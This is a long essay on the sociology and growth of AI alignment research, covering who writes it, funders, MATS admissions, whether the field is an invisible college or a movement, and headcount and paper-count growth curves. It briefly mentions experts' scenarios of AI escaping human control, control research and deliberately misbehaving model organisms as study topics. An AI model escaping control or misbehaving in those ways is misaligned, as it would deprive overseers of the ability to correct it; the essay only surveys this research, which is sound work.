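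Both studies help show where the field of AI safety ends, but a group can be isolated from its neighbours even if its members hardly know each other. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, so anyone who wrote only for the Alignment Forum is missing from their map.

### Who writes the literature

Kirchner and colleagues made the only published count of alignment writing per author that seems to exist. They gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, up to early 2022. Most authors had written fewer than five items, and six people had written more than 60 each. They then used the titles and abstracts to sort the articles by similarity into five groups, and listed the five most prolific authors in each. Adding up those authors' articles gives an upper limit on their share, because an article that two of them wrote together counts twice:

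| Subject | Articles | Share by the top five authors, at most | Usual outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations (formal and conceptual groundwork) | 988 | 45% | Alignment Forum |
| Agents (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | 29% | arXiv |
| Human values and preferences | 670 | 25% | Alignment Forum |
| AI governance | 383 | 18% | Alignment Forum |
| Tools (systems such as language models) | 593 | 13% | arXiv |

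Foundations research looks like the work of a small core. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 of its articles, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote more than 90 each. Research on language models was much less concentrated. Armstrong is among the top five authors in four of the subjects and Christiano in two, but nobody else is in the top five for more than one. Alignment may well have had several invisible colleges in 2022, if it had any, with a couple of people who belonged to more than one.

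A forum post can be a page long, so counting it as equal to a paper favours people who write many short pieces. The results also depend on which work counts as alignment research. The most prolific authors on agents were Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, robotics researchers at Berkeley, and many of their papers would count as ordinary machine learning under a narrower definition. Kirchner and colleagues' first collection also missed many recent arXiv papers. It showed a sharp drop after 2019, which disappeared once they trained a program to find more.

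Since 2022 the balance has probably moved further from the Forum. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a 2026 database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to pick out those on AI safety. The creator, a former financial trader, thought that academics had written most of them to advance their careers. The method largely misses forum posts, and the post gives no count per author, so we can't tell from it whether a small core still writes a large share.

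Other searches find many alignment papers in venues with little connection to the Forum. Annotators for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers from the main archive of computational linguistics and judged 497 to be about alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a close reading of 94 influential papers, started from four it treats as canonical, each with more than 1,000 citations. All four are machine learning papers by people at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. But Christiano, the first author of the oldest, was also a prolific writer on the Forum, so the core and the wider field share at least one leader.

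*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that academics and people in industry had rarely heard theoretical terms common in AI safety. One such term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources. The AI safety researchers knew less than the other groups about some standard machine learning concepts. One would expect these differences if safety researchers learned their subject from one another, but only about ten of them took part in the survey.

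### Who confers standing

Membership of the Alignment Forum confers standing much as an invitation to Price's circuit did, since it depends on the approval of existing members. Researchers who post there also seem to value roughly what Price's elite valued. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, the community gives more credit for original research than for building organisations.

Funders also have a large influence on the area. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation with close ties to effective altruism, has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and a small circle of like-minded donors pays for many of the training programmes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames Anthropic's leaders and their allies among grantmakers for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.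 If he is right, a few people can influence which problems researchers choose. But Hendrycks prefers other research, and the promise of looking inside a model might have attracted young researchers anyway. The publication Transformer, which reports his view, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

A funder can shape an area, as the US National Cancer Institute did with reverse transcriptase, without being part of a college. Alignment also has new sources of money and status. The British government's AI Security Institute has announced 60 grants from a £27 million programme in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Many people who publish on alignment can also earn promotion at a university or company without the Forum's approval.

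Standing matters more when readers can't easily check the work. The organisers of the new journal argue in *An alignment journal features and policies* that feedback on forums and preprints is "extremely uneven and illegible", and that only the most popular pieces reliably get expert scrutiny. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of independent checking in ten alignment papers, and none cited a replication, an outside audit or tests by another team. The sample is very small, Navaie assessed it alone, and a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it appears. A better test would follow well-known results for several years and count how many other teams had tried to reproduce them.

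### How newcomers get in

MATS is the clearest example of beginners entering the field through its core, since established researchers choose and train them. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Personal contacts also help outside MATS. Alex Altair, who recently picked researchers for his own small team, said it was "just so much easier" to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger.

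Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a longer route, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), follows the online forums and ends up at an AI company. The student is hypothetical, but they say the path is close to one that real people take. They find that the community builds itself and its knowledge in four ways: through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They call it an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Because the paper studies culture, it doesn't show how often members talk to each other or who recruited whom.

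Newcomers can also enter the area through universities. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says that universities have plenty of students who want to work on AI safety, and some academics in language technology have begun to supervise interpretability projects because students and funders want them. Such a student might publish several alignment papers without meeting anyone from the Forum. Applications to MATS have also risen twentyfold, so it turns away most applicants, and some of them presumably enter the area anyway.

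One could find out how much the core controls entry by recording the supervisors, mentors and first co-authors of everyone who published their first alignment paper in a given year. Nobody seems to have done this.

### A college or a movement?

Alignment research might also fit the description of a scientific/intellectual movement, which Frickel and Gross (2005) define in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others" in the intellectual community. Such a movement resembles a political one, with organisers, recruits and a programme for change. Frickel and Gross expect one to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it can get money and jobs, has places to meet potential recruits, and presents its ideas in a way that fits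 its audience's concerns.

Some alignment researchers knew the theory early on. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, interviewed Frickel about it in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). When he asked who might use it, Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field.

The two descriptions lead to different expectations:

| | Invisible college | Movement |
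|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Researchers who meet a member of the core | Recruits whom members seek out, including people who have not started research |
| Critics outside | Not essential to the group | Essential, because without resistance there is no movement |
| Disagreement inside | Members copy one another until they agree, or the group splits | Members argue over details but keep a common programme |

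The campus groups, career advice and prizes fit a movement better than an invisible college, because Price's elite had no need to advertise for students. So does the resistance from other academics. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe", and Saphra compares their suspicion to the way people react to someone recruiting for a religion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 32 hostile papers, and AI ethics researchers were more likely than AI safety researchers to write such papers.

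The beginning fits less well, because Yudkowsky had no academic position when he founded MIRI and so was not a high-status scholar with complaints about his field. Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley did have that status and helped make the subject respectable, but Russell's centre dates only from 2016.

The evidence on internal disagreement is thin and fits either description. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Most of those who described a route to catastrophe described an AI system escaping human control, but some doubted the usual version of that story. The interviewees supported several research directions, and their complaints about the community included insularity and a lack of independent thought. All 17 took the danger to humanity seriously, so the sample excluded anyone who had left the field because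 they did not.

The descriptions can also both be true. According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on their article, Frickel and Gross count invisible colleges among the resources a movement can draw on. The writers on foundations could be a college within a movement that also includes campus organisers, donors and people who work on government policy.

The difference between a movement and an invisible college will matter more as resistance fades. A movement that wins over its field should gradually merge into it, with newcomers arriving through ordinary degree programmes, but a college can last for decades inside a respectable subject, as the group theorists' did until they finished classifying the finite simple groups. The conference track, the planned journal and the British grants are what one would expect if the movement were succeeding. Whether a college survives will depend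 on whether the leading researchers still send their drafts to each other first.

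## Where AI alignment research sits on a growth curve

Alignment research is clearly growing fast, but it is much harder to say whether the field is near the bottom, middle or top of an S-shaped curve, partly because people disagree about who counts as an alignment researcher. In June 2026 two AI safety researchers argued in a forum post headed *PSA* that almost nobody works directly on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. Most counts are much larger because they cover all of AI safety.

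### Counting people

In September 2025, one person estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (each one person's full-time work) did technical AI safety research and about 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. They listed organisations, looked at their staff pages and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. The same person had counted 300 in technical research and 100 in other work in 2022.

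An exponential curve fitted the technical series best, with FTEs growing by 21 per cent a year and organisations by 24 per cent. The doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate), is 3.6 years for FTEs and 3.2 years for organisations.

The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but the new list had 620. Growth may have sped up, but the model was already too low in 2022, when it estimated about 200 people in the field and the count was 300. The new list also included organisations that the old one had missed.

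Because the 2025 list gives founding dates, it can also be used to recount 2022. Organisations that existed by the end of that year account for about 400 of the technical staff and 290 of the others:

| | 2022, as counted then | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 400 | 620 | 15–27% |
| Other | 100 | 290 | 490 | 19–70% |

Most of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work therefore comes from a longer list. But the recount probably understates the growth rate, because it assumes that each organisation always had its 2025 staff. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards, when the company had only just started.

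A straight line fitted the non-technical series well from 2010 to 2025, although growth seemed to speed up around 2023. If growth is linear, the same number of people join each year and the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

One reader thought the technical curves looked S-shaped, and the compiler replied that they flattened at the end only because 2025 was not over. That can't be the whole explanation, because the decline began before 2025. Grouped by the year their organisation started, the technical staff number about 142 for 2022, 136 for 2023, 83 for 2024 and 24 for 2025. A better explanation is that organisations founded in 2024 had had less than two years to hire, while all the staff Anthropic had hired by 2025 are counted under 2021. Curves built this way tend to flatten at the end even if the field is growing steadily.

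A researcher at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley objected that the list counts people at AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics and several Chinese groups. He thought his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Another reader noticed that revisions had always raised the earlier figures, and suggested that the current total might need to rise by 50 to 100 per cent, to between 900 and 1,200 technical researchers. The non-technical list counts too many people. It includes 25 at a Cambridge research centre, but a member of that centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions.

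Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. At growth of 21 per cent a year, the technical total would have reached about 750 by September.

### Counting papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University that trained a model to find safety-related articles in a large database. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with yearly output growing by 315 per cent, or about 33 per cent a year. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research as a whole grew by 121 per cent over the same period, or 17 per cent a year. The updated safety count, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with an especially big rise in 2023, though safety was still only about 2 per cent of AI research.

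ETO's definition takes in algorithmic fairness and gender bias, and it covers only articles with English titles or abstracts. Counts limited to frontier AI at the main conferences show much faster growth. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* did the same for 55,794 papers from three of the ten, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS:

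| Year | Silva, ten conferences | Share of all papers | Three conferences | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | – | – | 999 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS because it had not yet taken place. Both series doubled about once a year up to 2025. The conferences also grew. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a rise of about 26 per cent a year. At that rate, a subject with a constant share of these papers would have doubled every three years.

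The agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than it looks, because models from the same company, DeepSeek, classified the papers in both, using similar definitions. Other definitions give very different results. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety in their co-authorship study, Silva's model put only 27 per cent in the same category. It classed most of the others as work on reliability or as general machine learning.

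The number of papers doubled every year, while the headcount doubled every three or four years. Part of the gap comes from authors outside the organisations on the headcount's list. In the three-conference count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers checked for 2026. These organisations and funders supported more papers every year, but most of the growth came from papers without a known link to them.

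This is a problem for the view that an invisible college drives the growth of alignment research, because in Crane's theory the core recruits the newcomers. The search for links missed perhaps 10 per cent of affiliations, and it can't detect a student who took up the subject after talking to someone at MATS. But these omissions are unlikely to account for five out of every six papers.

All these series omit forum posts, although much of the early alignment literature appeared on the Alignment Forum. About 80 people posted there in six months of 2022, but nobody seems to have published a later count. The three-conference study lists forum posts as possible future work.

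### Applicants and money

Applications to training programmes show how many people want to join the field. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the programme accepted 33 per cent of applicants in 2022, which implies roughly 100 applicants. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) reports that it received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers.

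Places grew about fourfold while applicants grew more than twentyfold. The programme was not short of mentors either, since it accepted only 27 per cent of the mentors who applied for winter 2026. As the programme grew, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. The ratings would probably fall if good recruits were running out, though mentors may grade fellows against one another.

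*AI safety undervalues founders*, written by a leader of MATS, puts annual growth in the number of people working in AI safety research at 25 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for fellowship applications. The 25 per cent figure is close to the headcount's 21 per cent, but the two are not independent because MATS supplied data for the headcount. The number of applications also overstates the number of potential researchers, because one person can apply to several programmes.

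Other programmes have grown alongside MATS. Anthropic has trained more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65 per cent of whom have published work from the fellowship. One April 2026 estimate is that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships during the year, more than three times the 2025 technical headcount. Either the headcount is about to jump, or most of these people will leave the field, go on to another fellowship or take jobs that the headcount does not include.

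Funding has also increased. Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable funding, reports that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025 and 75 worth $240.6 million for part of 2026. The average grant grew from $1.7 million to $3.2 million, so more of the money is probably going to expand existing organisations. The public list omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, which would put the 2026 total already well above that of 2025.

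### Trying to fit the curve

Silva places an "inflection" between 2023 and 2024, when safety's share of papers rose from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent. Silva uses the word to mean a take-off, not the midpoint of a logistic curve, after which growth slows. The number of papers at the three conferences rose by 53 in 2023, 269 in 2024 and 374 in 2025, so yearly output had not passed its midpoint by 2025.

Growth had slowed in percentage terms, however. Output multiplied by 3.7 in 2024 and by 2.0 in 2025, and percentage growth always slows on a logistic curve. The only logistic curve that passes exactly through the figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 has a ceiling of about 970 papers a year. Output passed that ceiling in 2026, when ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 papers, before NeurIPS had added any.

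Headcounts do not establish the ceiling either. On the 2025 list, organisations founded by 2019 account for about 134 technical staff, those founded by 2022 for about 400, and the active total in 2025 is about 620. A logistic curve through these points has a ceiling of about 700, which would mean that the field has almost finished growing. But the 2022 study estimated past growth at 28 per cent a year, and its count of 300 implies growth of 27 per cent a year since then. Because these rates show no slowdown, the data are consistent with any ceiling from about 700 people upwards.

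The next table shows why a few more years of data may not settle the matter. Each curve passes through 620 people in 2025 and is growing at an annual rate of 21 per cent at that moment:

| Ceiling | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74 | 266 | 620 | 880 | 952 |
| 2,000 | 158 | 328 | 620 | 1,014 | 1,283 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 347 | 620 | 1,084 | 1,544 |
| None | 198 | 350 | 620 | 1,098 | 1,608 |

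For 2022, the curves differ by 84 people, less than the difference of about 100 between the two counts for that year. A ceiling of 1,000 should become noticeable by 2028. With a ceiling of 2,000, the total in 2030 would still be only 20 per cent below the exponential curve, a gap slightly smaller than the 2022 forecast's error after three years.

### Parts at different stages

The total also combines subjects with very different histories. Agent foundations is the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Evaluations test what AI models can do. The headcount assigns each organisation to one category, and Silva does the same for each paper:

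| Subject | Staff in 2022 | Staff in 2025 | Conference papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 17 | 8 | 37 |
| Interpretability | 57 | 122 | 761 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 0 | 100 | 11 |

The staff figures are totals from the 2025 list, and they again assume that each organisation's staff stayed constant. They are rough because the list puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability.

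Agent foundations looks like an area past its peak. The fall in staff comes from MIRI, which the list moves from research to advocacy in 2024. The subject's share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, but this was because other safety research grew. Its own conference output was about 6 papers in 2020 and 8 in 2025. Foundations was the largest subject in Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 collection, which included forum posts. Nobody has repeated that count, so the size of the fall in writing is unknown.

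One reply to the *PSA* post said that theoretical alignment was "in a slump" because it is hard to see how such work fits language models. Companies had built capable systems by trial and error, without the general theory of intelligence that many people had once thought necessary. If so, researchers lost confidence that solving the theoretical problems would help, rather than running out of problems to solve. Another reply disagreed, noting that the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work is meant to apply to language models, but conceded that more incremental work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves.

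Interpretability is still growing, from about 19 conference papers in 2020 to about 420 in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 56 to 33 per cent because other subjects grew faster. The combined share of evaluations and work on attacking, defending and restraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Interpretability may therefore be further along its growth curve than those subjects, though its falling share doesn't prove that it has reached the midpoint.

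Evaluations grew from almost nothing, mainly through METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. Very few conference papers cover this work because these organisations often publish their own reports. The three-conference study also found few papers on the newest subjects. Across all years, it found 9 on control, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned, and 5 on model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them.

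A research area made up of many subjects can keep growing exponentially even if each subject follows its own S-curve, provided new subjects start before the old ones level off. Where alignment research as a whole sits on its curve therefore depends mostly on how many new subjects are still to come, which curves fitted to the existing subjects cannot predict.

### A ceiling that moves

A logistic curve also assumes a fixed ceiling. In alignment research, the ceiling depends on how much funders give, how many people companies hire, and what AI systems can do. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a non-profit that received over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned a large expansion. It had been counted as having 15 people in the headcount.

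Suppose the ceiling K itself grows at a steady rate g, while the field would grow at a rate r if it had unlimited room. The number of people N can then settle into steady growth at the rate g. Putting dN/dt = gN into the logistic equation gives

N/K = 1 − g/r

If r is 30 per cent a year and g is 20 per cent, the field stays at a third of its ceiling and grows by 20 per cent a year indefinitely. Its growth looks exponential, although the ceiling slows it throughout. If funding then stopped increasing, the ceiling would stay fixed and the field would still triple before levelling off.

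Nobody knows r or g for alignment research, but the large surplus of applicants suggests that places and jobs limit growth more than interest does. Part of the shortage is of managers, not money. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, argued on the EA Forum in 2026 that the supply of researchers had matured and that a lack of generalists now limited the field's growth, especially its ability to spend large sums well. New programmes for founders and organisers could raise this limit within a year or two.

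The field is also vulnerable to a cut by one funder. The three-conference study found Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in 10. A cut by Coefficient Giving could slow the field's growth even if plenty of good problems remained, much as the loss of outside support seems to have ended diffusion research among rural sociologists. But companies, governments and universities pay for much of the newer work, which a cut would affect less.

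Progress in AI can raise or lower the ceiling on the field's growth. More capable systems create new things to study and make the subject seem more urgent, which attracts people and money. If AI systems later became easy to align, or if ordinary AI companies absorbed the work, separate alignment organisations might stop growing while the research itself continued. Headcounts are already ambiguous, because someone who makes a commercial chatbot more honest may be classed as an alignment researcher or as a product engineer.

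AI agents now also write code, run experiments and read papers, so the number of people no longer measures how much research gets done. Silva's study is a small example, since sorting nearly 70,000 abstracts by hand would have taken a team months. If agents take over the tasks that beginners used to learn on, organisations may hire fewer beginners, and the number of people could level off while the number of papers keeps growing. Judging by headcount alone, the area would then seem to have passed its inflection point.

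### What would show an inflection point

The most useful measurement would be an annual count of each organisation's employees, made by the same rules every year. If it grew at a steady 21 per cent a year, a technical field of 620 people would add about 130 in the first year, 158 in the second and 191 in the third. Two or three years of shrinking additions would be good evidence of an inflection point, but one year would not, because the closure of one large organisation or a delay in one funder's grants could cause it.

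Conference data would be more informative if they counted authors publishing their first safety paper, a number that AI writing tools distort less than the number of papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept papers every year, so comparing each conference with its own earlier years would also get around the missing NeurIPS figures for 2026. Looking up these authors' earlier supervisors and co-authors would show whether the newcomers had any link to the core.

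Data on applications, places and spending would help explain a slowdown. If applications fell while programmes had unfilled places, fewer people would want to join. If applications kept rising while places fell, the likelier cause would be money or management. If both kept rising but graduates could not find research jobs, hiring would be the limit, and AI agents might be one reason. MATS already has most of the figures on its own applications and places, but a slowdown there might just mean that applicants had gone to its competitors.

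Each of these series needs separate figures for the main subjects. By 2028, interpretability could be gaining fewer new authors each year while control gained more, and the total would not show either change. For agent foundations, the simplest check is to repeat Kirchner and colleagues' count of forum posts and preprints using their original categories, which would show whether the people who left MIRI's research programme stopped writing or kept writing elsewhere.
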